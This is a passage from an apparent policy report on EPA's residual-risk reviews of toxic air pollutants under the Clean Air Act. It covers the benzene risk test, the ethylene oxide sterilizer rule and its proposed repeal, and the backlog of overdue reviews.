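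EPA disliked having to separate the steps. It complained that the court had made it judge whether a risk was acceptable without considering the benefits of the activity that caused it, which "EPA (or anyone) would normally" consider. People do accept risks partly for what they get in return, but the person who bears the highest risk from a chemical plant may get very little from it. The first step gives that person some protection regardless of the estimated cost.

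### How EPA first applied the test

The 1989 rule covered five sources of benzene. One had disappeared, because makers of maleic anhydride, an industrial chemical, had all switched to a cheaper raw material. EPA reached these decisions on the other four, with costs in 1988 dollars:

| Source | Maximum individual risk under the decision | Expected cancers | Yearly cost of the next control | Decision |
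|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vents at ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 20 in a million | One in about 300 years | $0.2 million | No federal limit |
| Benzene storage tanks | 30 in a million | One in 25 years | $1.3 million | New standard, without the next control |
| Coke by-product plants | 200 in a million | One in 20 years | $8.8 million | New standard, without the next control |
| Leaks from equipment | 600 in a million | One in 5 years | $75 million | Existing standard kept |

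The decision on storage tanks shows how the second step works when the first is straightforward. Better seals and fittings would reduce the maximum individual risk from between 40 and 400 in a million to 30 in a million. The next most effective control would not lower it further and would prevent one cancer every hundred years. It would cost $1.3 million a year, or $130 million for each cancer prevented, so EPA required only the better seals and fittings.

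The standard for coke by-product plants made a much larger difference. EPA estimated that without it, the maximum individual risk would be 7,000 in a million and there would be about two cancer cases a year. The standard would cut the plants' benzene emissions by about 97 per cent. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that EPA expected the final benzene rules to cut emissions by 20,000 tons within two years.

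The estimates for coke by-product plants and equipment leaks were still above the 100-in-a-million benchmark, but EPA accepted both. It said it had probably overstated the emissions from the coke plants, and that 200 in a million was "comparable" to 100 given the uncertainty. Recent information suggested that emissions from equipment leaks were much lower than EPA had estimated, but EPA had not had time to produce better estimates. It thought a rough correction would bring the risk close to the benchmark.

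EPA may well have been right about the emissions, but these judgements mattered because EPA cannot use cost to excuse an unacceptable risk. If it had accepted the estimate of 600 in a million and found that risk unacceptable, it would have had to demand further controls, regardless of the $75 million a year and its doubt that the technology would work. An official who wants to avoid that result has a strong incentive to find the estimate too high, so the ceiling is less strict in practice than it appears from the two-step test.

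### Why one in a million is a trigger

Congress wrote this test into the Act in 1990 by preserving EPA's interpretation from the 1989 benzene notice, which the residual-risk provision cites by volume and page. But Congress also added that, for carcinogens, EPA "shall promulgate standards" for a source category if the technology-based standard does not reduce the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk to less than one in a million.

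The 2006 review of synthetic organic chemical makers tested what that sentence requires. Some of the industry's 238 facilities left people with risks above one in a million, so EPA agreed that it had to issue standards. It proposed two options, one somewhat stricter than the existing rule, and then readopted the existing rule unchanged. According to its data, no facility posed a risk above 100 in a million, and two were exactly at that level.

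The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Louisiana Environmental Action Network argued that the new standards had to bring everyone's risk down to one in a million. Otherwise, they said, the sentence would be practically meaningless, because Congress would have ordered EPA to act on a risk above one in a million but let it leave that risk unchanged.

The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in 2008. The judges noted that the sentence requires EPA to issue standards but doesn't specify how strict they must be. The preceding sentence does, requiring an ample margin of safety without distinguishing carcinogens from other pollutants. The Senate's bill had a fixed limit for carcinogens, but Congress adopted the more flexible House version.

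The judges also relied on Congress's reference to the benzene notice, in which EPA had treated a risk of one in a million as a goal and about 100 in a million as the maximum. The environmental groups argued that Congress had meant only to protect the existing benzene regulations from change, or to preserve the test for pollutants that do not cause cancer. The judges answered that Congress had preserved EPA's "interpretation" of section 112, which is broader than a set of benzene limits, and that benzene is itself a carcinogen. They also rejected the groups' objection to considering cost. Judges are normally reluctant to read an ambiguous part of the Clean Air Act as allowing EPA to consider cost, but the benzene notice had expressly included cost in the second step.

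The remaining complaint was that the sentence would do nothing. The judges conceded that it was "relatively anodyne" on EPA's reading, but thought it still had a purpose. Congress often imposes a procedure without dictating the result, and here EPA must hold a formal rulemaking once the risk exceeds one in a million, with a proposal, public comments and a final decision that opponents can challenge in court.

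Another part of section 112 also supports the court's conclusion. The Congressional Research Service explains that EPA may remove a source category from regulation on cancer grounds only if the lifetime risk is one in a million or less. Congress therefore knew how to make that number a condition that EPA has to meet. Still, the groups' reading was plausible. The judges called the provision a "deliberately ambiguous compromise" and said that EPA's interpretation was reasonable, though "not an inevitable one". They decided the case under a rule of deference that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The 2008 ruling still stands, because the Supreme Court said it was not calling earlier decisions under that rule into question.

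For the plant at 39 in a million, the ruling means EPA must hold a rulemaking but may end it without changing anything. People with risks between 1 and 100 in a million get further protection mainly when EPA considers it affordable.

Compliance with the risk-based standard can also be delayed. Under the U.S. Code, if a plant's owner starts building after EPA proposes the technology-based standard but before it proposes the risk-based one, the plant has ten years from the start of construction to meet the risk-based standard. Coke ovens that met a series of especially strict technology-based limits received a longer delay and did not have to comply with a risk-based standard until 2020. In exchange, their operators had to give the surrounding communities the results of any risk assessment EPA carried out.

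### What the calculation leaves out

In principle, EPA should calculate residual risk from the most that plants may lawfully emit, but inventories usually record what plants actually emitted, which can be much less. The median coal-fired power unit, for example, emitted less than a seventh of the dust that the 2012 limit allowed. If the imaginary benzene plant emitted a quarter of its allowance, it could legally quadruple its emissions, which would raise the maximum individual risk from 39 to 156 in a million.

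Calculating risk from the emission limits will usually overstate it, because operators rarely emit as much as the limits allow, partly to leave a margin for days when emissions run high. In its more recent reviews, EPA generally estimates the risk from both actual and allowed emissions. If the two estimates are far apart, EPA knows it could tighten the limit at little cost and prevent emissions from rising later.

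The inventory may also miss plants altogether. In the 2006 review, only 44 per cent of sources answered the trade association's questionnaire. The environmental groups argued that the dirtiest plants had the most reason not to reply. EPA answered that it had heard from both high and low emitters and had filled gaps in the data with cautious assumptions. It had also checked the results against the National Emissions Inventory, a broader database that draws on reports from state and local agencies, tribes and industry.

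The D.C. Circuit accepted this because EPA only had to act reasonably, and better data would have taken more time and money. That is a fair legal standard, but EPA's check was loose. EPA claimed only that the highest risks in the two datasets were of the same order of magnitude. Two plants were already at the benchmark of 100 in a million, so an error much smaller than an order of magnitude could have put them over it.

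The broader database showed higher risks at some sites. EPA explained that it counted all the toxic pollutants from each site, while the review covered only those from synthetic organic chemical production. A review of one source category can therefore exclude much of what a site emits. At one of three high-risk sites, synthetic organic chemical production accounted for less than half of total emissions. EPA was right to separate those emissions when regulating that category, but neighbours breathe pollutants from the whole site.

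The same difficulty arises when different plants are close together. If three plants in three source categories each add a risk of 39 in a million at the same house, the person living there faces a combined risk of 117 in a million, but EPA reports only 39 in each review. The 1989 notice listed nearby facilities and combined emissions among the factors for the first step, and EPA considered them for ethylbenzene and styrene plants, where they made no significant difference. But EPA can choose whether to consider these factors. When the environmental groups complained in 2008 that it had neglected "clusters" of nearby facilities, the judges dismissed the point without discussing it in detail.

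Future growth gets even less attention. EPA's 2006 decision relied on emissions from 1999, which the court thought "a bit old" but acceptable, because the technology-based standards had been in force for several years and the groups did not claim that emissions had since risen. EPA calculated the risk as if those emissions would continue for 70 years. Over that time, a plant may expand or a second one may open nearby. A developer may build houses closer to the fence, which would raise the maximum individual risk even if emissions stayed the same. Change can also make an estimate too high, as it did for maleic anhydride plants, which stopped using benzene.

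Potency is the least certain input, even for benzene, which scientists have studied directly in people. EPA's unit risk comes mainly from a study of 1,165 men who worked in American rubber plants. Nine of them died of leukaemia, compared with an expected 2.7. Nobody measured benzene in the plants' air before 1946, so researchers had to reconstruct the men's exposure. One team estimated higher exposures than another, which made each unit of benzene look less dangerous. This disagreement accounts for the whole range from 2.2 to 7.8 in a million.

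The workers' exposures were also far higher than those of people living near a plant. EPA assumes that risk falls in proportion to exposure, so it draws a straight line from the workers down to the neighbours. A researcher named Crump tried 96 combinations of assumptions about the disease, the workers' exposure and the shape of that line. His highest estimate was nearly 300 times his lowest. For the house with 5 micrograms of benzene, the highest gives the familiar 39 in a million and the lowest gives about 0.13 in a million, which is too low to trigger a rulemaking.

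EPA keeps a straight line between exposure and risk as a cautious default, because too little is known about how benzene causes leukaemia to justify another shape. Some evidence from Chinese workers suggests that each unit of benzene may do more harm at low exposures than at high ones, so the true risk could be above or below EPA's range. EPA says that nobody can currently determine the true cancer risk.

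For other pollutants, EPA may have only limited tests on animals. It said in 1989 that it would give an estimate based on such tests less weight than the same number for a known human carcinogen. A potency value can also change after the review. The value for ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, changed ten years after EPA reviewed the plants that use it.

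## Whether the risk question may be asked again: the ethylene oxide dispute

Ethylene oxide is a gas that kills microbes without heat, so companies use it to sterilize catheters, pacemakers and other devices that steam could damage. It is used to sterilize roughly half of all medical devices, according to AP's *EPA moves to weaken pollution limits on chemical used to sterilize medical* (2026). People who breathe it for years have a higher risk of breast cancer and lymphoma. EPA reviewed the risk from sterilization plants in 2006 and found it acceptable. In 2024 it reviewed the risk again, found it far too high at some plants and set stricter limits. EPA now argues that it had no power to carry out the second review.

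### From the 1994 standard to the second review

EPA issued the first standard for commercial sterilizers in December 1994. It limited ethylene oxide from three places: the vent that empties the sterilization chamber after a cycle, the vent of the room where treated products give off leftover gas, and the exhaust that clears the chamber when workers open the door. In the late 1990s, explosions occurred at several plants that burned the exhaust gas to destroy it. EPA removed the limit on the chamber exhaust in 2001 because it could not be sure that plants could control the exhaust safely.

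The residual-risk review was due by the end of 2002, but EPA finished it in April 2006, together with the first technology review. EPA left the 1994 standard unchanged, finding that it already gave an ample margin of safety and that further controls would bring "at best, minimal" reductions at a very high cost. EPA took its estimate of the gas's potency from California's environmental agency, which had built on EPA's own 1985 assessment. EPA acknowledged that it was already working on a new assessment, but did not wait for it.

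Commenters had asked EPA to allow for changes that might raise the risk later, such as new houses near a plant. EPA answered that it did not need to, because it had authority to "revisit (and revise, if necessary) any rulemaking if there is sufficient evidence". Both sides now dispute the meaning of that statement.

EPA completed the new potency assessment in December 2016. It found the gas 60 times more carcinogenic than previously thought, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal EPA moves to roll back recent limits on ethylene oxide* (2026). Imagine a house where a sterilizer adds a steady 0.02 micrograms of the gas to each cubic metre of air, and suppose that the old potency value puts the lifetime cancer risk there at 2 in a million. The new value gives:

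2 in a million × 60 = 120 in a million

The family's estimated cancer risk has gone from just above EPA's goal of 1 in a million to above its benchmark of 100 in a million, even though the plant emits no more than before and the family breathes the same air.

EPA's second technology review of sterilizers was due in 2014, and in 2022 environmental groups sued because EPA still had not done it. EPA settled by promising a final rule by 1 March 2024. The settlement covered only the technology review, but EPA chose to add the second risk review, which it called "discretionary".

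That review covered 88 plants. EPA concluded that about 23 of them posed high lifetime cancer risks to people nearby, and that the risks at some were among the highest it had found in any residual-risk review.

### The 2024 limits

The rule that EPA published in April 2024 combined three kinds of standard. EPA set limits for the first time on the air inside work areas and brought back limits on the chamber exhaust. It tightened some existing limits through the technology review. For plants that use large amounts of the gas, it then added these stricter limits based on risk:

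| Where the gas escapes | Plant's yearly use of the gas | Required reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Sterilization chamber vent | 30 tons or more | 99.99% |
| Sterilization chamber vent | 10 to 30 tons | 99.9% |
| Aeration room vent | 30 tons or more | 99.9% |
| Aeration room vent, existing | 10 to 30 tons | 99.6% |
| Chamber exhaust at smaller emitters | 60 tons or more | 99.9% |
| Indoor storage, dispensing and handling before aeration | 40 tons or more | 98% |
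| Handling after aeration | 20 tons or more | 98% |
| Handling after aeration | 4 to 20 tons | 80% |

Small differences between these percentages mean proportionally large differences in emissions. If 30 tons of gas reach a chamber vent in a year, a 99.9 per cent reduction lets 60 pounds escape and a 99.99 per cent reduction lets out 6 pounds.

EPA also required continuous monitors at every plant that uses at least 100 pounds of the gas a year. It exempted smaller users because the risk from them would be acceptable even without controls. EPA expected the rule to cut emissions by about 21 tons a year, or more than 90 per cent. Seven of the 88 plants already met the new standards when EPA adopted them, according to Truthdig's *Trump EPA Moves to Repeal Regulation of Cancer-Linked Chemical Ethylene Oxide*.

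Existing plants had two years, until April 2026, to meet the risk-based limits and three years, until April 2027, to meet the others. The trade association for sterilizers and a coalition of environmental and community groups each challenged the rule on the same day in June 2024. The cases are on hold while EPA reconsiders the rule.

### The exemptions and the proposed repeal

In July 2025 President Trump gave certain sterilization plants two more years to meet each deadline in the 2024 rule. Kann (2025) reported in *Trump extends time for ethylene oxide facilities to comply with new rules* that some of the plants are in Georgia, and Truthdig put the total at about 40. The plants must meet the older standards in the meantime. Environmental and community groups have sued Trump and EPA over the exemptions.

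In March 2026, EPA proposed to rescind all the limits in the table above. The proposal would also make continuous monitoring optional, because EPA had based that requirement on the second risk review. Plants could instead test their equipment once a year and track readings such as the temperature of the chamber where they burn the gas.

The proposal would keep most of the new technology-based limits, although some press accounts described it as a repeal of the whole rule. Existing aeration vents in plants that use at least 10 tons of ethylene oxide a year would still have to reduce emissions by 99.6 per cent, which three-quarters of the plants in EPA's data already achieve. EPA would lower the requirement for new aeration vents from 99.9 to 99.6 per cent, so that a plant can connect a new vent to the ducts and control equipment it already has.

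EPA also wants to drop a requirement that plants seal their work areas to capture all the gas. It relies partly on a narrower reading of the pulp-mill case, *Louisiana Environmental Action Network*, in which the D.C. Circuit made EPA add limits for pollutants that an old standard had missed. EPA had sometimes read the decision to require limits for missed vents and leaks as well, but it now proposes that the duty covers only missed pollutants. If that reading is upheld, a technology review could leave out part of a plant's emissions as long as EPA already limits the same pollutant elsewhere on the site.

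EPA estimates that with these changes the industry would emit 7.8 tons a year more than under the 2024 rule, giving up more than a third of the expected 21-ton reduction. Companies would save $630 million between 2026 and 2045. EPA put no dollar value on the extra cancers, saying it lacks a method for doing so. It also claimed, without a figure, that a safer supply of medical equipment would benefit national security. In 2024, EPA had consulted the Food and Drug Administration and expected the rule not to harm the supply of devices.

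The comment period closed on 15 May 2026, after EPA extended it by two weeks. EPA appears not to have issued a final rule by early October 2026. The April deadline for the risk-based limits passed while the comment period was open, so owners without an exemption had to prepare for limits that EPA was proposing to abolish.

### The argument from wording

EPA's legal case has four premises and relies most on a difference between two provisions of section 112. Congress ordered EPA to repeat the technology review at least every eight years but included no such instruction in the residual-risk provision. Courts generally presume that Congress acts deliberately when it includes words in one part of a law and omits them from another, so EPA infers that Congress authorised only one risk review. *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, notes that EPA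 acknowledges inferring this limit on its authority from the section's language and structure.

The contrast does show that Congress imposed no duty to repeat the risk review. EPA said the same in 2024, while defending its second review. *Citizens for Pennsylvania's Future v. Wheeler* (2020) also supports this conclusion. In that case, a federal district court in California rejected environmental groups' argument that EPA must carry out a new risk review whenever it revises a standard in a technology review. The present dispute is instead about whether EPA may choose to carry one out.

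Anyone defending the second review has to find a source for EPA's power to conduct it. It is not enough that section 112 contains no prohibition, because a federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, a point EPA makes by quoting the Supreme Court. If a law required a landlord to inspect a boiler every year and the wiring once, nobody would read it as forbidding a second inspection of the wiring. That comparison only partly supports EPA's opponents, because a landlord, unlike an agency, needs no permission to inspect his own building.

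Two sections of the Act might authorize a second risk review. Section 301 gives EPA a general power to make regulations, and EPA cited it in 2006 when it said that it could revisit any rule. Section 307 sets procedures for many kinds of rule, including "the promulgation or revision of" standards under the residual-risk provision. In 2024 EPA argued that Congress must therefore have expected such standards to change. EPA now answers that "revision" covers cases in which it might have to change a standard because it lost in court or received a petition that it is legally obliged to consider.

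That answer is possible, but section 307 does not limit the word in that way. EPA's position is also a little awkward, because its proposal criticises the 2024 rule for relying on the absence of a prohibition and then says that "nothing in the relevant statutory language precludes" EPA from repealing the risk-based limits. Removing a rule that an agency believes unlawful may need less authority than imposing a new one, so the two arguments can be reconciled. Still, EPA would have to explain what happens if scientists find that a chemical is much safer than they thought. If a risk-based standard is final, EPA could not use a new risk review to relax it either.

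### The deadline, finality and past practice

EPA's second premise concerns the deadline. The residual-risk provision twice requires EPA to issue any standard within eight years of the technology-based one. The 2024 limits came thirty years after the 1994 standard (EPA wrote twenty in its notice, which seems to be a mistake). EPA argues that allowing it to set risk-based limits so late would destroy the timetable Congress wrote.

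The premise that EPA's power ended after eight years is the weakest of the four, because EPA's own first reviews were late. It reviewed sterilizers more than eleven years after setting their standard and synthetic organic chemical makers after twelve. For makers of polyether polyols, which are ingredients of plastic foams, it set the standard in 1999 and finished the review in 2014. If the power ended after eight years, EPA had no authority for any of these reviews, yet the D.C. Circuit upheld the one for synthetic organic chemicals in 2008. EPA can fairly reply that finishing a required review late is different from doing a second one, but then its objection is to the second review, and the eight-year limit adds little to it.

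The third premise is finality. EPA says that a discretionary review could come at any time and for any industry, and that section 112 contains no test for when to hold one. Companies could never treat the risk question as closed, and some industries would face stricter treatment simply because officials had picked them. EPA adds that even the first risk review was a fallback in case Congress did not legislate on the remaining risks.

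EPA has a point about the missing test. When it decided to hold the second review in 2024, it considered the health effects of the gas, the impact on nearby communities and how the reductions would be distributed. These considerations are sensible, but EPA could have cited them for many industries. A law that allowed repeat reviews would be better if it named a trigger, such as a large change in a potency value. A court could also limit the problem by requiring EPA to give good reasons for each choice, as courts do with other discretionary decisions.

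On the other hand, companies never had much finality under section 112, since any technology review can lead to new limits. EPA's reading would make only the risk finding final, even where that finding rested on evidence that EPA has since replaced.

The fourth premise is past practice, since EPA had never completed a second risk review until 2024. In its press release, EPA called the step "unprecedented". In 2024 EPA had cited other rules it had revised without controversy, including emission standards for locomotives. EPA now replies that Congress wrote the locomotive provision quite differently, and that the other examples involved removing standards or correcting a floor. EPA seems right about these examples. But the lack of earlier second reviews is weaker evidence than it first appears, because EPA completed its earliest residual-risk review only in 2005 and was still finishing first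 reviews years later, so for much of the period it had few reviews to repeat.

The 2006 statement is harder for EPA to explain. EPA now says it was a general reference to the technology review, because that is where the phrase "as necessary" appears in section 112. But EPA made the statement in response to a comment about the risk assessment, and it cited section 301, not the technology-review provision. EPA also used the statement to justify leaving future housing and future emissions out of its risk estimate, saying it could review the risk again if they mattered. If EPA never had that power, the justification was wrong, and people who moved near a plant after 2006 lost a protection that EPA had told them they did not need.

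The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026), written by former EPA staff, calls the proposal "irretrievably flawed" on legal and public health grounds and asks EPA to withdraw it. Earthjustice's *Comments of Public Health and Environmental Organizations* (2026) says that finalising the proposal would be unlawful and that EPA should keep or strengthen the 2024 rule.

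Judges no longer have to defer to EPA's view, whether from 2024 or 2026, and the opponents of the repeal seem to have a slightly better case. Congress mentioned revisions of these standards in section 307, and in 2006 EPA claimed the power to repeat a risk review. The absence of a duty to repeat it fully explains why the statute words the two kinds of review differently. But none of this clearly gives EPA that power, and a court that reads agency powers narrowly could easily side with EPA.

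### Using the technology review instead

In May 2024, EPA used the same power to set limits for makers of synthetic organic chemicals and of certain polymers and resins. For synthetic organic chemicals, this reopened a risk finding that had survived the 2008 court challenge. These limits are also in doubt. Gardiner (2026), in *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled*, reports that the Trump administration has exempted scores of plants and is working to rewrite the rule.

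In December 2024 EPA also proposed a second risk review for polyether polyol plants. The first, in 2014, had found no need for tighter standards. The final rule, published in March 2026, shows how EPA would like to handle new evidence about risk. EPA dropped the second risk review but adopted most of the proposed ethylene oxide limits, with some changes, under the technology review. The limits cover process vents, storage tanks, leaking equipment, cooling systems and wastewater.

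Even without a second risk review, EPA may be able to act on a chemical that turns out to be more dangerous. EPA says that in a technology review it accepts a higher cost per ton for extremely dangerous pollutants. In 2024, for example, it accepted $2.2 million per ton for new aeration vents at sterilizers. When a potency estimate rises sixtyfold, each ton a plant captures prevents sixty times as many estimated cancers, so a control that once looked too expensive may become reasonable.

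In *EPA Yields to Industry in Air Pollution Rule for Chemical Manufacturing Plants*, a lawyer for the environmental group Earthjustice called the polyol rule's new standards "a vital and long-overdue step" but objected that EPA had left out the review of cancer risk and the requirement to monitor air at the edge of each site. Without the risk review, EPA does not have to decide whether the danger to the most exposed neighbours is acceptable, or to act regardless of cost if it is not.

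EPA can also choose not to act. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Rule Targets 15 Air Toxics, Drops Ethylene Oxide Limits* (2026) reported that, two weeks after the polyol rule, EPA issued a rule for smaller chemical plants that tightened equipment controls for other toxic pollutants but dropped the controls it had proposed for ethylene oxide. For sterilizers, the technology review would keep well over half of the emission cuts expected in 2024. Most of the cuts that EPA would give up come from the largest users of the gas.

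EPA's position is also in tension with its repeal of the power-plant limits a month earlier, when it used an old finding of low risk as a reason not to tighten a technology-based standard. For sterilizers, it says new evidence about risk belongs in the technology review. The two positions can be reconciled if EPA updates its risk estimates whenever it carries out a technology review. But Section 112 does not require these updates, and under EPA's reading the agency could not make them through a formal residual-risk review.

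### How dangerous is the gas?

The scientific dispute over whether EPA's 2016 potency value is too high is separate from the legal dispute over whether EPA may review risk more than once. A court could side with EPA on either one and against it on the other.

Industry groups have already challenged EPA's risk value for ethylene oxide in court and lost. In *Huntsman Petrochemical LLC v. EPA* (2024), they contested a 2020 rule for chemical plants, arguing that EPA should have used an alternative value from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality. They objected to EPA's choice of statistical model and worker studies, and to its estimates of the workers' exposure. The D.C. Circuit ruled for EPA because the challengers had not shown that it acted unreasonably. EPA did not have to prove that the value was correct, so the ruling does not stop it from changing the value later.

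EPA now proposes that the value is too uncertain to support the 2024 limits, and offers this as an additional ground for repealing them. Its most specific evidence is a memorandum that its own scientists wrote in 2019 about two choices in the assessment. Several models fitted the cancer data well, and another of them could have given a potency up to two times lower. EPA had also used a cautious upper estimate from its chosen model, and the central estimate could have been up to three times lower. Together, the two choices could have lowered the value by up to five times. The imaginary house with 0.02 micrograms of the gas shows how much this matters:

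| Potency value | Lifetime risk at the house |
|---|---|
| Used in 2006 | 2 in a million |
| EPA's 2016 value | 120 in a million |
| 2016 value, with a different model | As low as 60 in a million |
| 2016 value, with the central estimate | As low as 40 in a million |
| 2016 value, with both changes | As low as 24 in a million |

The uncertainty could change EPA's decision, because EPA might have to require more controls regardless of cost if the risk is 120 in a million, but could weigh the cost first if it is 24 in a million. Even the lowest estimate is twelve times the estimate based on the old value, so EPA would need evidence other than the memorandum to support the 2006 finding.

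EPA points out that the human body makes small amounts of ethylene oxide and that people also breathe it in from tobacco smoke and other sources, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a little more from a nearby plant. It also cites two studies of workers published since the *Huntsman* decision, including one that followed breast cancer deaths in a large American group for 62 years. EPA says it is "plausible" that new information could change its view, but it does not say whether these studies make the gas look more or less dangerous. It has asked the public for data but has not proposed a replacement value.

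Outside experts on EPA's Science Advisory Board reviewed a draft of EPA's assessment, and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review of the Texas assessment in 2025. Experts can therefore disagree about the science in good faith, and a new assessment might well produce a lower risk estimate than the 2016 one.

EPA complains in its press release that the second review used an "almost decade old" value for ethylene oxide. But the 2006 finding, which would again be EPA's most recent on residual risk from sterilizers, depends on a value based on a 1985 assessment.

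## What the reviews have achieved, and the case for each

EPA was late with both of its sterilizer reviews, by more than three years in 2006 and about ten in 2024. Delays like these are fairly common under section 112, and they matter to most of the arguments for and against each kind of review.

### The backlog

EPA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General, reported in *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk and Technology Reviews* (2022) that, as of 1 November 2021, the agency was late with reviews for 93 of the 169 source categories for which section 112 required them. EPA had not started work on 65 of those 93.

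| Review that EPA owed next | Categories | Overdue | Overdue by five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First combined risk and technology review | 16 | 14 | 7 |
| Later technology review, after a completed first review | 101 | 35 | 9 |
| Technology review of the looser standards for small emitters | 50 | 44 | 26 |

The table leaves out two categories whose standards no longer applied to any American plant. The longest delay was for copper smelters, whose first review was more than eleven years overdue.

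The middle row overstates how punctual EPA was. When EPA finishes a review late, the next one is due eight years from that date, so the count no longer shows the delay. EPA set its standard for pulp-mill combustion sources in 2001, and under Congress's schedule reviews were due in 2009 and 2017. EPA completed only one, in 2017, under a court order, yet the category counted as up to date in 2021.

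The delays go back to the start of the programme. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Clean Air Act* (2005) that 19 risk reviews were overdue when EPA had only just finished its first. A year later, GAO checked all 453 tasks that the 1990 amendments had set EPA for toxic air pollution. Of the 303 already due, EPA had completed 12 on time and 202 late, and had not completed 89, according to Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006).

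Late standards also delayed the risk reviews. EPA finished its first standards for large emitters in 2004, about four years late. Each risk review is due eight years after the standard, so EPA could not finish the last reviews until 2012 at the earliest, instead of 2008, according to GAO's *EPA Should Improve the Management of Its Air Toxics Program* (2006). Fourteen risk reviews were still overdue in 2021.

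EPA staff blamed the volume of work, lawsuits, a shortage of money and the competing priorities of each administration. The pace of reviews supports the first explanation. To review 169 categories every eight years, EPA would have to finish about 21 a year. Between 2015 and November 2021 it completed first reviews for 55 categories, or about eight a year. In 2020 it had the equivalent of 53 full-time staff and $6.7 million for this and related work. In 2021 it had slightly fewer staff and $3.6 million.

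The reviews also fall due in clusters. Based on the dates in the audit, EPA last reviewed 29 of the 101 categories in the middle row during 2020, so their next technology reviews are due between February and September 2028. EPA could have spread these reviews out by starting some early, because eight years is the maximum interval between them.

The Office of Inspector General asked EPA to work out how many people it needed and then to adopt a plan for clearing the backlog. EPA offered a staffing analysis by the end of 2023 and a plan by the end of 2024. It declined to promise to carry out the plan, because it might not get the money.

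### Lawsuits as the working timetable

The Clean Air Act lets anyone sue EPA for failing to perform a compulsory duty. Deadlines set through these "citizen suits" have largely replaced the timetable Congress wrote. EPA completed 54 of the 55 first reviews mentioned above under a court order or a court-approved settlement. In November 2021, its staff were working on all 14 overdue reviews that had a court deadline. They were working on only 14 of the other 79, and had begun most of those after an earlier recommendation from the Inspector General.

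In *Citizens for Pennsylvania's Future v. Wheeler* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described a pattern in which EPA waited to be sued, admitted that it was late and only then began work. Within a few years, federal courts had found that EPA had missed deadlines for more than 40 source categories. The judge thought that EPA had in effect replaced Congress's deadlines with later ones set by courts.

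Since EPA usually admits that it is late, the parties argue mainly about how much more time it should get. The judge does not weigh the costs and benefits of further delay, because Congress already did that when it chose the deadline. EPA gets the shortest time in which it could feasibly finish, and has to prove that it needs as long as it asks for. To do this, it usually breaks the work into stages. The Office of Inspector General gives the usual length of each for a combined review, which come to between 34 and 74 months in all:

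| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Set up a team and gather existing information | 5 |
| Ask plants for more information or tests | 0–28 |
| Prepare the data, model the risk and review the technology | 5–10 |
| Draft the proposal, get it approved and take public comments | 15–18 |
| Answer the comments and complete the final rule | 9–13 |

In the California case over coke ovens, environmental groups wanted final rules within 16 months and EPA wanted 36. The judge doubted that 16 months was feasible, because no court had ever ordered such a review so quickly and coke ovens were among the most complicated categories. But EPA's schedule included six months for two optional reviews by the White House budget office, and the judge said that people breathing the emissions should not have to wait for extra steps of that kind. EPA's eventual deadline was 26 December 2022, exactly 30 months after the ruling.

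A court order cannot make a badly prepared agency work quickly. Plants that burn hazardous waste emit arsenic, lead, mercury and dioxins, and the United States has at least a hundred such sources. EPA should have completed its first risk and technology reviews of them by October 2016 at the latest, but it started in the autumn of 2022, when environmental groups sued. It then found that the plants probably emitted listed pollutants that its standards did not limit, so it had to survey nine operators and then require tests. EPA asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia for a deadline of August 2026. In *Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League v. Regan* (2024), the court gave it until 31 December 2025, more than nine years after the original deadline.

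The suits get reviews done, but they let whoever sues choose the order. EPA has ranked categories by risk, using measures such as the highest individual cancer risk and the number of people with a risk above one in a million. It uses that ranking only when it has resources left after meeting its court deadlines and the administration's priorities. Senior EPA officials told GAO as early as 2006 that outside groups largely set the programme's agenda by suing.

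Critics of the Act also object to this. In *Modernizing Air Regulation*, published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Bakst complains of a "carousel of required review" that lets campaign groups direct the agency. The Congressional Research Service reports that members of the current Congress have introduced a bill to end citizen suits under section 112. If the bill passed and nothing else changed, EPA would still be legally required to meet the deadlines, but judging by the evidence from 2021, it would probably start few of the reviews.

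### What the reviews changed

The audits tracked whether reviews met their deadlines but included little about results. Neither the Inspector General in 2022 nor GAO in 2006 reported the total number of reviews that had found an unacceptable risk, the number that had tightened a standard, or the total cost of the changes.

National emission figures cannot show how much the reviews have achieved. EPA says that emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by 74 per cent between 1990 and 2017, a figure that Bakst cites as proof of success. But EPA completed its first residual-risk review only in 2005, so the reviews cannot have caused any of the decline before then. The first technology-based standards probably caused more of the decline. Senior EPA officials also told GAO that other clean-air programmes reduce toxic pollutants as a side effect, and industries may have changed their methods or closed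 plants for their own reasons. GAO concluded that EPA had no reliable data on how far its rules had reduced risk.

GAO could not find the programme's total cost either. EPA had estimated that complying with the 21 standards issued by 1999 would cost industry $780 million in 2000 and $840 million in 2010. Those were first standards, so the figures exclude the cost of anything a later review required. EPA had not put a monetary value on the health benefits, because it could not determine the health effects of small reductions in exposure to 187 substances.

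The results for individual rules varied a good deal. The 2005 review of coke ovens led EPA to tighten the technology-based standard and add a risk-based one. The 2006 reviews of sterilizers and synthetic organic chemical makers and the 2020 review of power plants led to no changes.

The largest reductions came when EPA returned to two of these industries in 2024, eighteen years after it had first reviewed them and decided that no change was needed. It expected its sterilizer rule to cut emissions by more than 90 per cent. Its rule for chemical plants would cut emissions by more than 6,200 tons a year and lower cancer risks near the plants by about 96 per cent, according to EPA estimates quoted in Earthjustice's *Community, Health, and Environmental Groups Sue to Stop Trump Administration's Toxic Air*.

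Other second reviews will not necessarily achieve as much, because EPA picked these industries on the basis of new evidence about ethylene oxide. The figures are also forecasts, and presidential exemptions have since delayed some of the cuts. It seems that a review can achieve a great deal where the first one relied on bad information, but that many reviews achieve little or nothing.

### Arguments over technology reviews

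Supporters of technology reviews argue that these reviews require less information than residual-risk reviews. EPA does not have to model where a gas drifts, count the people living nearby or determine how potent a chemical is. EPA staff told the Office of Inspector General that gathering data also takes less time without a risk analysis.

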